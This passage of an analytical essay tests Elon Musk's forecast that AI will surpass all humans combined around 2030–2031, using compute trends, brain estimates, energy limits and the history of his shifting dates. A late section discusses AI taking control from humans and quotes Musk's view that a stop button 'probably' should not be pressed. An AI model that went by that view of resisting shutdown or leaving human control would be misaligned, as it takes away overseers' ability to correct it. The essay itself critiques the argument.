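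Mathematics looks different on the work reading. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI had raised their productivity by about 50 per cent, even though it could often do in minutes what used to take hours. Doing mathematics also involves thinking of theorems worth proving, writing up the results and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI was still bad at some of this. If AI had made part of the job instant and left the rest unchanged, a 50 per cent gain would mean that this part had taken only a third of the working time. This is one person's guess, but it shows how AI could solve problems that nobody had been able to solve while people still did most of the work.

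### Bersin's objection

Josh Bersin, the industry analyst who disagreed with Musk in July, thinks Musk leaves out something close to the tasks that AI left to dynomight. Bersin divides intelligence into horsepower, information, judgement and wisdom, and says that people have different amounts of each and that AI "may lack quite a bit". On this view, the capacity reading measures only horsepower, and a count of solved problems may miss the judgement that went into choosing them.

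The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) made a related point about his own field, observing that anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but that most would teach nobody anything. Good problems are scarce, and Tao worries that mathematicians and AI are now using them up. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen to it.

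The best reply to Bersin is that "judgement" covers both a skill and a right. The skill is choosing well when the facts are uncertain, and people can assess it by its results. Legg and Hutter's measure already includes it, because an agent that doesn't know what kind of environment it is in has to weigh the possibilities and decide when to experiment. People can even partly test whether a problem is fruitful, in Tao's sense, by checking later what it led to. AI may still be worse than people at this kind of judgement, but Musk's forecast covers that ability, and AI could catch up.

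Braverman's argument is more about mathematicians' right to decide what their field is for. They have that right because the field is theirs, just as a patient may refuse an operation that a better-informed surgeon recommends. The right isn't an ability that AI could surpass, so people could keep it even if Musk's forecast came true.

Bersin also says that intelligence is all about "being human". If this is a definition, no machine could ever exceed human intelligence, whatever the evidence, so the objection is not very informative. Bersin doesn't seem to hold to it strictly, as he also reflects on the intelligence of trees. His argument that a comparison should include judgement is stronger. For the problem reading, this would mean adding questions such as whether to go to war or how to bring up a child, where people disagree about the right answer even decades later. Nobody has drawn up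 a list of such questions that could be scored like djbinder's 100.

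## Does growth in computing support a date of 2030 or 2031?

Musk made a similar forecast in April 2024, when he told Tangen that AI's "sentient compute" would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. DailyAI reported his reasoning that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", and perhaps every six to nine months. He also cited almost daily breakthroughs in software.

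The argument seems to be that AI compute is growing exponentially and must therefore eventually exceed the total capacity of all human brains. It also seems to assume that AI becomes more capable as its compute grows, so machines with more computing capacity than people will also have more intelligence. Musk never stated that last step, but without it he has only made a forecast about computing capacity.

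On the capacity reading, which compares chips with brains in operations per second, the latest figures suggest that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence around the end of 2031. That is half a year after Musk's window closes, a small difference given that his forecast was a one-line reply on X. But estimates of the computing needed to match one brain vary by a factor of 10,000, and the calculation assumes that companies will be spending about $26 trillion a year on AI hardware and data centres by 2031.

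### How much computing matches a brain

The most thorough estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, one of which counts the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second to match the brain.

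In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as the brain. That software might be very hard to write, so a chip that reaches this speed won't necessarily match the brain's performance.

### The calculation

The number of years until AI chips match all human brains is

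doubling time × log₂(people × operations per second per brain ÷ present AI compute)

The logarithm counts how many times AI compute still has to double.

The research institute Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. According to Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), one H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at the low precision that AI companies now commonly use. The chips running at the end of 2025 could therefore perform about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second.

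Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ each come to 8 × 10²⁴, the equivalent of four billion H100s at about two brains per chip. That is about 250 times the AI total, so AI compute has to double eight times to match it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total AI compute will soon grow at the same rate, and eight doublings will take six years, until the end of 2031.

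Neither the brain figure nor the doubling time is certain, so the table gives the date for a range of both.

| Operations per second per brain | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | late 2026 | end of 2026 | spring 2027 |
| 10¹⁴ | autumn 2028 | mid-2029 | summer 2030 |
| 10¹⁵ | summer 2030 | end of 2031 | end of 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | summer 2032 | mid-2034 | spring 2037 |
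| 10¹⁷ | mid-2034 | end of 2036 | summer 2040 |

The seven-month column comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which used sales since 2022 and so included the surge of 2023. Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate adds 3.3 doublings, which take about two and a half years at nine months each. On the lowest estimate, AI is overtaking humanity about now.

Two of the fifteen dates fall between mid-2030 and mid-2031, and a third falls in the last weeks of 2031. With a nine-month doubling time, the date falls in Musk's window only if a human brain is equivalent to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Both numbers are well inside Carlsmith's range, so the date is possible. But they differ by a factor of only 2.5, while the range covers a factor of 10,000, so nobody could have picked out those twelve months from this evidence.

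Elhefnawy (2022) mentions a much larger estimate of the brain's computing power, by Jack Tuszynski and colleagues, of about 10²⁸ operations per second. It applies if consciousness depends on quantum effects inside nerve cells, though Elhefnawy notes that such theories have no empirical support so far. Even with that figure, the formula gives a date of 2064. Exponential growth makes up for almost any error in the brain estimate if it continues long enough, so the forecast depends heavily on whether growth continues.

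### Tenfold a year

Musk's growth rate of tenfold a year was too high. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2024, just before he spoke. The total grew eightfold over the next 21 months, but at Musk's rate it would have grown 56-fold. Even OpenAI, which grew faster than the industry, only about quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

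His rate doesn't fit his own date either. Starting from 2.5 million H100s, tenfold growth would have matched eight billion brains by mid-2027, two years before the date he gave Tangen. It would have taken until 2029 only if matching one brain took about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, near the top of Carlsmith's range. He may have had such a figure in mind, or allowed himself a margin. It seems more likely that he never did the calculation and that "five years" was a round number.

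### Which chips count

Only some AI chips run systems that resemble a mind. The five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and Musk's own xAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 per cent of those running. Many of the others run systems that select posts for people's feeds or do similar work, and Musk presumably wouldn't call those systems sentient.

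If only the five developers' chips count and their share stays the same, the date is about a year later. Their share has probably been rising. But if all five quadrupled their compute every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using every AI chip in the world by about the end of 2027. After that they could grow only as fast as the total, and the date would return to the end of 2031.

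Operations per second are also a crude measure of what a chip achieves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the manufacturers' peak specifications and warns that real performance can differ. If chips reach a third of their peak in practice, the date moves to early 2033. But memory and the connections between chips have improved faster than raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, AI would match humanity in the summer of 2029. A single year is weak evidence for a trend, though, and gains from keeping chips busier presumably end once they are always busy.

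The calculation also counts every person's brain as working around the clock, including those of babies and people who are asleep. Counting each brain only for a full-time worker's hours brings the date forward to spring 2030.

### Kurzweil's earlier version

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published a similar calculation in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶. He expected that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing. The computers bought each year would then have about the same capacity as all human brains combined.

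Kurzweil is better known for two other dates. He expected that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person, a forecast about matching one human. For 2045 he predicted the "singularity", when each year's new machine intelligence would be about a billion times that of all humanity today. Musk's date matches a third Kurzweil date, between these two, that Kurzweil did not treat as a turning point.

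So far Kurzweil's forecast of total computing looks only a few years too early. The chips sold in 2025 could perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations per second, and if that figure grows 2.5-fold a year, a single year's sales would reach 10²⁶ in 2034. But the industry has spent more than he expected, on chips that are much more expensive for their performance than he predicted. Spending on AI alone is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, a level he expected for all computing in 2030. At the prices in Epoch AI's data, $1,000 spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly an 860th of his figure for the early 2030s. Price-performance doubles about every two years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and at that rate it will have improved only about eightfold by 2031.

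Higher spending has therefore made up for much of the shortfall in chip improvements. That can't continue indefinitely, because spending can't grow faster than the economy for long.

### Can the growth continue?

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Spending must therefore rise by about 90 per cent a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $26 trillion in 2031, more than a fifth of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", and its projection covers only the next few years. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of five companies paying for the chips, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was already on course to exceed the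 cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

The case for continued growth rests on demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent so far in 2026, which suggests that chips are not in oversupply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. If AI also speeds up growth across the whole economy, an amount equal to a fifth of today's output will be a smaller share of future output. AI could raise economic growth long before it matched eight billion people, so this argument doesn't assume its own conclusion. It does require an unprecedented boom to start within about three years.

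Suppose instead that spending keeps growing at its recent rate of 70 per cent a year until 2028, then stays at $2.9 trillion a year. Companies would still add more compute each year than the year before, because chips would keep improving. Even if none of the old chips wore out, AI would not match humanity until about the start of 2036.

Musk has worried more about supplies than money. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, he said chips had been the constraint in 2023, voltage transformers were becoming the constraint in 2024, and in a year or two it would be "just electricity supply". He was confident that the industry would overcome each constraint.

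Musk was right to expect trouble with power, but chips remained a problem too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March that shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) listed slow grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment as constraints. Some projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland will never be built, because their combined power demand far exceeds what the local grids can support.

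The IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). By a rough calculation, the nine-month doubling would need far more. OpenAI ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, four billion H100s would need 4.4 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity use today. But chips are becoming more efficient. OpenAI's figures imply about a third more computing per watt each year, which would reduce the total to about 760 gigawatts by the end of 2031. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest single AI system of 2030 would use 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, so 760 gigawatts would power more than eighty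 such systems.

By the end of 2030, a year before parity, AI would already be drawing about 400 gigawatts, or 3,500 terawatt-hours over a year. That is three and a half times what the IEA expects all data centres to use. If the IEA is right and AI uses all of the data centres' electricity, the chips will have the capacity of about 900 million brains at 10¹⁵ operations each, far short of eight billion. At 10¹⁴ operations each, the same electricity would be just enough to match all eight billion.

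A defender of Musk's date can say that the IEA's projection assumes existing policies, and that companies desperate for power will find ways around slow grids. Musk himself plans to put data centres in orbit, where they would not need a grid. So far, the shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. Epoch AI reported in November that the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through the manufacturer Broadcom had doubled in a single quarter. Growth is less steady at the largest sites. Cottier found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but he expects nothing much bigger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

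A nine-month doubling time looks plausible for another two or three years. For it to last until the end of 2031, either the economy would have to be transformed or power capacity would have to grow much faster than the IEA expects. Otherwise, the calculation gives a date in the mid-2030s, using Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

### Does equal compute mean equal intelligence?

Mathematics suggests that capability can lag years behind compute. There are perhaps 100,000 research mathematicians. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, their brains are equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and Nvidia sold more than twice that capacity in the first half of 2022. Yet AI did not begin to resolve famous open problems in large numbers until 2026, so the hardware existed about four years before developers had the software to use it. If the lag were similar for the rest of human thinking, and chips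 matched humanity's computing power at the end of 2031, AI would not match humanity's intelligence until about 2035.

Someone who shares Musk's view could answer that part of the wait may already be over. Developers discover how to train AI while compute is still growing, and a method that works can run on every chip in the world as soon as it exists. On this view, there is no reason to count four years from 2031. The success in mathematics also came when AI chips had only about 1 per cent of the capacity of all human brains, so AI can overtake people in a subject long before it matches them in hardware. Its owners can direct enormous numbers of chips at one subject, whereas most people are neither able nor willing to spend their lives on number theory.

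This is a good answer, but it also weakens Musk's argument. If AI can pass humanity in one field with a hundredth of humanity's computing capacity, and could still trail in another with equal capacity, then the date when AI's total capacity passes humanity's has no special importance. The past decade has shown fairly clearly that more compute makes AI more capable, but it doesn't follow that AI with the computing capacity of eight billion brains will think as well as eight billion people.

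### Better algorithms

Better software lets the same chips do more. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year. Hardware growth, at the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, adds one and a third doublings a year, for a combined total of about two and a third. At that rate, AI would match humanity in mid-2029 if its software was already as efficient as the brain at the end of 2025.

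The software probably wasn't that efficient. If it needed ten times as much computing as a brain to do the same thinking, the date moves to late 2030, and any ratio between about 6 and 29 gives a date in Musk's window. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it must vary greatly between tasks. Still, this is probably the best case for his date that uses only ordinary trends, and it leaves some room for growth in computing to slow down.

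A more dramatic version of the argument starts from the falling price of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), compares AI and human research effort and concludes that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. According to the forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, the cost of running AI has fallen about tenfold a year since 2022, while the amount of hardware running it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could support 25 times as many AI workers each year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. That fits the paper's conclusion if human research effort grows by a little under 5 per cent a year.

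If the amount of work AI can do grows 25-fold a year, Musk's forecast is too cautious, and the starting point hardly matters. If AI did the work of a million people at the end of 2025, it would do the work of eight billion by autumn 2028. If it did the work of only 4,000 people, it would reach eight billion by mid-2030.

The argument's weak point is that the falling price applies only to work AI can already do. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Developers first reach a level at great expense and then learn to do it cheaply, so a business can buy far more of last year's intelligence for the same money. But a lower price doesn't enable last year's AI to do tasks it couldn't do before. The 25-fold rate describes growth in the work AI can already do, while the all-humans forecast also depends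 on how quickly AI learns to do the rest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. They may well be right, but growth that slow wouldn't support Musk's date. If a hundredfold slowdown means growth of 24 per cent a year instead of 2,400, an AI workforce equal to a million people would take about 42 years to equal eight billion. Their conclusion that research will speed up can therefore be correct even if the estimated growth rate is far too high, but a forecast of four to five years can't.

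### AI that improves AI

All these dates assume steady growth, but AI is starting to do some of the research that makes AI better. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. If it less than doubles efficiency, the loop still helps, but less over time.

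AI is doing more of this work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply it by 4,096, so the pace can't last long. The figure also measures how much the researchers use AI rather than what they discover. An engineer who has an agent write ten versions of a program and keeps one has used ten times as much AI, but the program may be only slightly better.

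The main reason to expect a limited effect is that AI research requires experiments, which need chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and training and serving users. If the number of automated researchers grows 25-fold while the compute for experiments grows 2.5-fold, each researcher has a tenth as much compute. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models and writing more efficient code. Human researchers already do all of this, but they have less time for it than a thousand AIs working around the clock would. Automated research could plausibly bring the date forward by a year or two, or by more if each round of improvement came faster than the last.

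The loop would produce more chips and power stations much more slowly. Forethought expects that robots will eventually build factories that build more robots, rapidly expanding the supply of energy and compute. But it expects this to begin after AI has automated mental work, and to go more slowly. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought tentatively estimates that, even with abundant AI to direct the robots, the first doublings would take about a year each. If robots started building data centres in 2029, their number would have time to double only two or three times by the end of 2031.

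## How Musk's dates have moved, and which have come due

Trends in computing allow a date of 2030 or 2031, but they also allow other dates, so the forecast's credibility depends heavily on how reliable Musk's dates are. None of his forecasts that AI will exceed all humans combined has come due yet, but the predicted date moved 14 to 26 months later in the roughly 26 months between April 2024 and June 2026. His forecasts that AI will exceed any single human have shorter horizons. The ones for 2025 were wrong, although AI has since come much closer to meeting them, at least in mathematics.

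### Before 2024

Musk's early statements named several different events. In June 2017, he responded to a survey in which academics and industry leaders expected AI to do any task as well as people by about 2060. In a tweet reprinted by Fortune (2022), he put the date "closer to 2030 to 2040" because "progress is exponential". This is close to a forecast of when AI will match a single human. It is also the most cautious date he has given, at 13 to 23 years ahead, and may prove the most accurate.

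By 2020 Musk had shortened his forecast for AI overtaking humans to less than five years, so it came due in 2025. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* called this a significant revision of earlier estimates and compared it with Kurzweil's 2045. But Kurzweil's date is for a far more extreme event than AI overtaking humans.

Two years later he had moved his date to 2029, telling Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely be here by then, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2023, at the first international AI summit, he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would become "smarter than the smartest human". Inquirer Tech's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* quotes him as saying it was "hard to say exactly what that moment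 is", but within a few months he was giving a specific date.

### The all-humans forecasts

| Made | Occasion | What Musk said | Date implied | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | X post | "probably", by 2029 | 2029 | 5–6 |
| 8 April 2024 | Talk with Tangen | "probably", in five years | April 2029 | 5 |
| October 2024 | Riyadh summit | one or two years, then "probably three" | late 2028 to late 2029 | 4–5 |
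| December 2024 | X post | "maybe" 2027 or 2028; "~100%" by 2030 | 2027 or 2028 | 2–4 |
| January 2026 | *Moonshots* | "confident", by 2030 | 2030 | 4–5 |
| 22 January 2026 | Davos | "probably", by 2030 or 2031 | 2030 or 2031 | 4–6 |
| March 2026 | X reply | three years, event unclear | spring 2029 | 3 |
| 21 June 2026 | X reply | "probably", in four or five years | mid-2030 to mid-2031 | 4–5 |
| July 2026 | *The Economist* | "may", in around five years | mid-2031 | 5 |

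The first of these was an answer to Kurzweil, who had just told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would match any person by 2029. Musk thought this far too slow. He wrote that "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined", as FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes the post. So he kept Kurzweil's year and attached it to a much bigger event. (The exact day comes from Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed predictions.)

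In Riyadh that October, Musk made the forecast in two steps. AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and matching all humans combined would take "probably three years from that point", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. Copying the AI could take it from matching one person to matching eight billion in that time, if there were enough chips to run the copies. At the tenfold yearly growth in computing that Musk believed in, capacity would multiply by 1,000 in three years, so the chips would need to run eight million copies of the first such AI on the day it appeared. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, capacity would multiply by only about 16, so they would need to run around 500 million copies that day.

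In January 2026, Musk gave 2030 on *Moonshots* as the year AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence, and was "confident" of it, according to Fortune. Later that month at Davos, he said 2030 or 2031.

In March, someone on X shared a video claiming that humanity had three years left, and Musk replied that this sounded about right. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) treated his reply as a date for AI surpassing human intelligence. But spring 2029 is more than a year after the date he had given at Davos for AI surpassing any single human, and nearly a year before his date for it surpassing all humans combined. He may only have been agreeing with the mood of the video, so the calculations below leave out this reply.

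Musk gave no date for his forecast in his most recent remarks on the subject. On 1 December, in the first episode of *Tablet* magazine's podcast *God Coded*, he said that digital intelligence would exceed that of all humanity by several orders of magnitude and that not even a population of trillions could compete with it, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*. Neither that article nor the long extracts translated by the Chinese site Huxiu gives a year. Growth rates explain why he gives population so little weight. A trillion people would be 125 times today's population, but AI compute growing 2.5-fold a year would increase by the same factor in a little over five years.

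### How fast the date is moving

Slippage is the number of months a forecast date moves later, divided by the number of months between the two forecasts. Musk's forecasts in his talk with Tangen and his reply to Diamandis are the easiest to compare, because he gave both as a number of years from the day he spoke. Five years from April 2024 is April 2029. Four or five years from June 2026 is June 2030 or June 2031, which is 14 or 26 months later. The forecasts were about 26 months apart, so the slippage is 0.54 if Musk meant four years and 1 if he meant five.

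A slippage of 1 means that the event never gets any closer. With a lower figure it does, but slowly. Each year that passes shortens the horizon by only 1 − s years, where s is the slippage, so an event that is H years away today arrives after

H ÷ (1 − s) years

With a slippage of 0.54, Musk's four years become almost nine, which extends the forecast to early 2035. The middle of his range, 4.5 years, extends to the end of 2045 with a slippage of 0.77. These dates show where his forecast would end up if he kept changing it at the same rate, not when AI will exceed human intelligence.

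The slippage depends on which forecasts are compared. Between the Riyadh and June forecasts, the middle of the range moved from April 2029 to December 2030, or 20 months in 20 months. Since the December 2024 forecast of "maybe" 2027 or 2028, the date has moved about three years in a year and a half, a slippage of 2. A straight line through the midpoints of all eight forecasts with a clear date and event rises by about one year per year, or a little under 0.9 without the December 2024 post.

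Nearly all of the shift in Musk's date, about a year and a half or two years, came between his 2024 statements and his 2026 ones. During 2024 the date did not move later, and in December it moved earlier. From January to July 2026 it stayed roughly the same. Because the eight points fall into two clusters, a straight line through them can't show whether the date slides continuously or Musk changed his mind once, during 2025.

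### "~100%"

The December 2024 post is hard to reconcile with anything Musk has said since Davos. He put the probability that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". If that meant 99 per cent, and "by 2030" included the whole of that year, he saw a 1 per cent chance that it would happen in 2031 or later. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that "Roughly five years is my guess". That points to the middle of 2031, so he presumably now saw no better than an even chance that it would happen by the end of 2030.

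Lowering a probability from 99 per cent to 50 takes very strong evidence. The odds fall from 99:1 to 1:1, so for someone who updates by the rules of probability, the new evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if AI was going to miss the date as if it was going to meet it. No evidence that strong appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026. AI hardware grew more slowly than Musk had predicted, but AI itself kept improving quickly.

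The simplest explanation is that Musk used "~100%" to mean he felt very sure, not to give a probability. He may also regard 2030 and 2031 as the same date, since both are about five years off. Either way, readers can learn little from his stated confidence, and the "probably" of June 2026 may deserve no more weight than the "~100%" it replaced.

### Habit or revision?

The date may have moved because Musk says "five years" about anything large and fairly distant, so the predicted date gets later as time passes. Or he may have learned something in 2025 and revised an honest estimate.

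Musk has forecast several different developments within about five years. In February 2026 he predicted that in five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). On *Moonshots* he said he expected AI to give people better medical care within five years than anyone can get today (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He gave "~5 years" for his satellites in June, and "less than five" for AI in 2020. It would be surprising if medicine, satellites, orbital data centres and AI that exceeds combined human intelligence all took about the same time.

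The case for revision has some support, however, because Musk's dates have roughly followed a rule he gave in Riyadh. He said there that AI would match all humans about three years after it matched one, so a delay in the first date should delay the second. When the end of 2025 approached without an AI smarter than any human, he postponed that date by one or two years, to the end of 2026 or 2027, and the all-humans date moved by about the same amount. His later forecast also fits the rule. In August 2026 he expected AI to do anything digital by the end of 2027, and three years after that is the end of 2030, in the middle of his June window.

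Revising the forecast to match actual hardware growth would have delayed it by more than two years. Musk's argument to Tangen relied on tenfold growth a year, or 100,000-fold over five years. At the actual rate up to the end of 2025, about 3.3-fold a year, a 100,000-fold increase would take 9.7 years, until late 2033. Better software could shorten that, and Musk did mention software, but he has never explained why he moved the forecast by only two years when its main number was so far off.

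Both explanations probably contain some truth. Musk seems to have a rough model in which AI surpasses one person soon and all of humanity a few years later, and he moves the second date when he misses the first. The habit would then lie mostly in how he sets the first date, which was 21 months away in April 2024, 12 to 24 months away in October 2024, 11 to 23 months away in January 2026 and 16 months away in August 2026. If he always puts that date a year or two away, the date for surpassing humanity will stay four or five years away.

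Musk's statements in 2027 and 2028 should settle whether he is working towards a fixed date. If he is, he will be saying "three or four years" by the middle of 2027 and "two or three" a year later.

### Who is in control in 2036

In the exchange behind *The Economist*'s video title, about humans losing control in ten years, Musk said he thought human control was unlikely by then, but his wording was ambiguous. Zanny Minton Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would have lost control, and according to the transcript of *Elon Musk on AI*, he answered "I think it is unlikely." Literally, this means that people will probably keep control. But he immediately added that AI would be so far ahead that it was "hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge", comparing humans to chimpanzees.

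This argument is incomplete because people design and train AI, decide how many systems to make and own the power supply, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over humans. Musk's best answer would be that these advantages aren't worth much against something vastly more intelligent, which may persuade people to give them up one at a time. He didn't make this case in the interview, but he did say that he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance.

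Beddoes also reminded him of his old estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity. The range goes back at least to Riyadh, where he gave it as the chance that AI "goes bad". This time he said the risk was "not zero". When she asked whether 10 to 20 per cent still stood, he replied that in the long run we are all dead and talked about the heat death of the universe. So the written summary that accompanies the transcript is wrong that Musk "maintained" the estimate.

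Musk doesn't think losing control of AI would necessarily be a disaster. In December, according to the extracts on Huxiu, he said his favorite future was the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also thought people should remain as a safety net, since nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is.

Musk invited viewers to see "where we stand in 2036", which makes the ten-year forecast easier to hold him to than most. He thought only a world war was likely to interfere. But if AI surpasses humanity later than he predicted, the loss of control should also come later, because his comparison with chimpanzees works only if AI is already far ahead.

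### The single-human forecasts

These forecasts are the only ones that have started to come due.

| Made | What AI would do | By when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | any task as well as people | 2030–2040 | not due |
| 2020 | overtake humans | 2025 | missed |
| 2022 | reach AGI | 2029 | not due |
| March to May 2024 | be smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | missed |
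| October 2024 | do anything a human can do | October 2026 at the latest | missed |
| Late 2025 | reach AGI | maybe as soon as 2026 | open |
| January 2026 | be smarter than any human | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | open |
| August 2026 | do anything digital at a superhuman level | end of 2027 | not due |

The table shows that Musk's dates haven't always moved later. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that the April 2024 forecast was much bolder than Musk's previous one, which had put full AGI in 2029. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and many other people shortened their forecasts too.

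Musk repeated the 2025 date several times. When Logan Kilpatrick of Google asked him in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, Musk answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). In his December post, he still thought the 2025 date was increasingly likely.

AI was not smarter than every human at the end of 2025. The best AI system had scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The average human tester, recruited from the general public, scored 60 per cent, and panels of at least two people could solve all the tasks. AI came closer in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, which would have earned a gold medal, but a few of the teenage contestants solved all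 six.

Musk seems to have reached the same conclusion. In October 2025 he gave Grok 5, xAI's next big model, a 10 per cent chance of achieving AGI, according to the *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) on Intelligibberish, an anonymous website. A few weeks before the deadline he told xAI's staff that the company might achieve it in the next couple of years, perhaps in 2026. At Davos he gave the new date without mentioning the old one.

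In April 2024, AI already knew more than any person and could write faster in more languages, yet Musk still expected the event to be more than a year away. He must have meant something more than these abilities, so they don't show that his 2025 forecast came true.

The Riyadh version has fared even worse because it covered "anything that a human can do", which includes cooking, plumbing and nursing. In September 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that no humanoid robot in use was still anywhere near 1 per cent as productive as a person.

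### What changed in 2026

AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in the second half of 2026 went well beyond what any one person has done in so short a time. If Musk had predicted in 2024 that AI would be better than any single mathematician at solving such problems by the end of 2025, he would have been off by less than a year. A miss that small is a reason to be careful about dismissing his dates as fantasy.

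But much intellectual work, unlike mathematics, doesn't have answers that a computer can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement by giving AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would get about 46 pairs right, give or take five, and the best model got about 55. So it probably had a little judgement, but the sample is too small to be certain.

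In November, Sarah Wang reran the August test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A score slightly below chance on 92 pairs may be bad luck, but if judgement were improving along with mathematical ability, the newer models should have beaten the old score, and none did. Human experts also agreed with the test's labels only about three-quarters of the time, so the test may partly measure the fashions of a small field.

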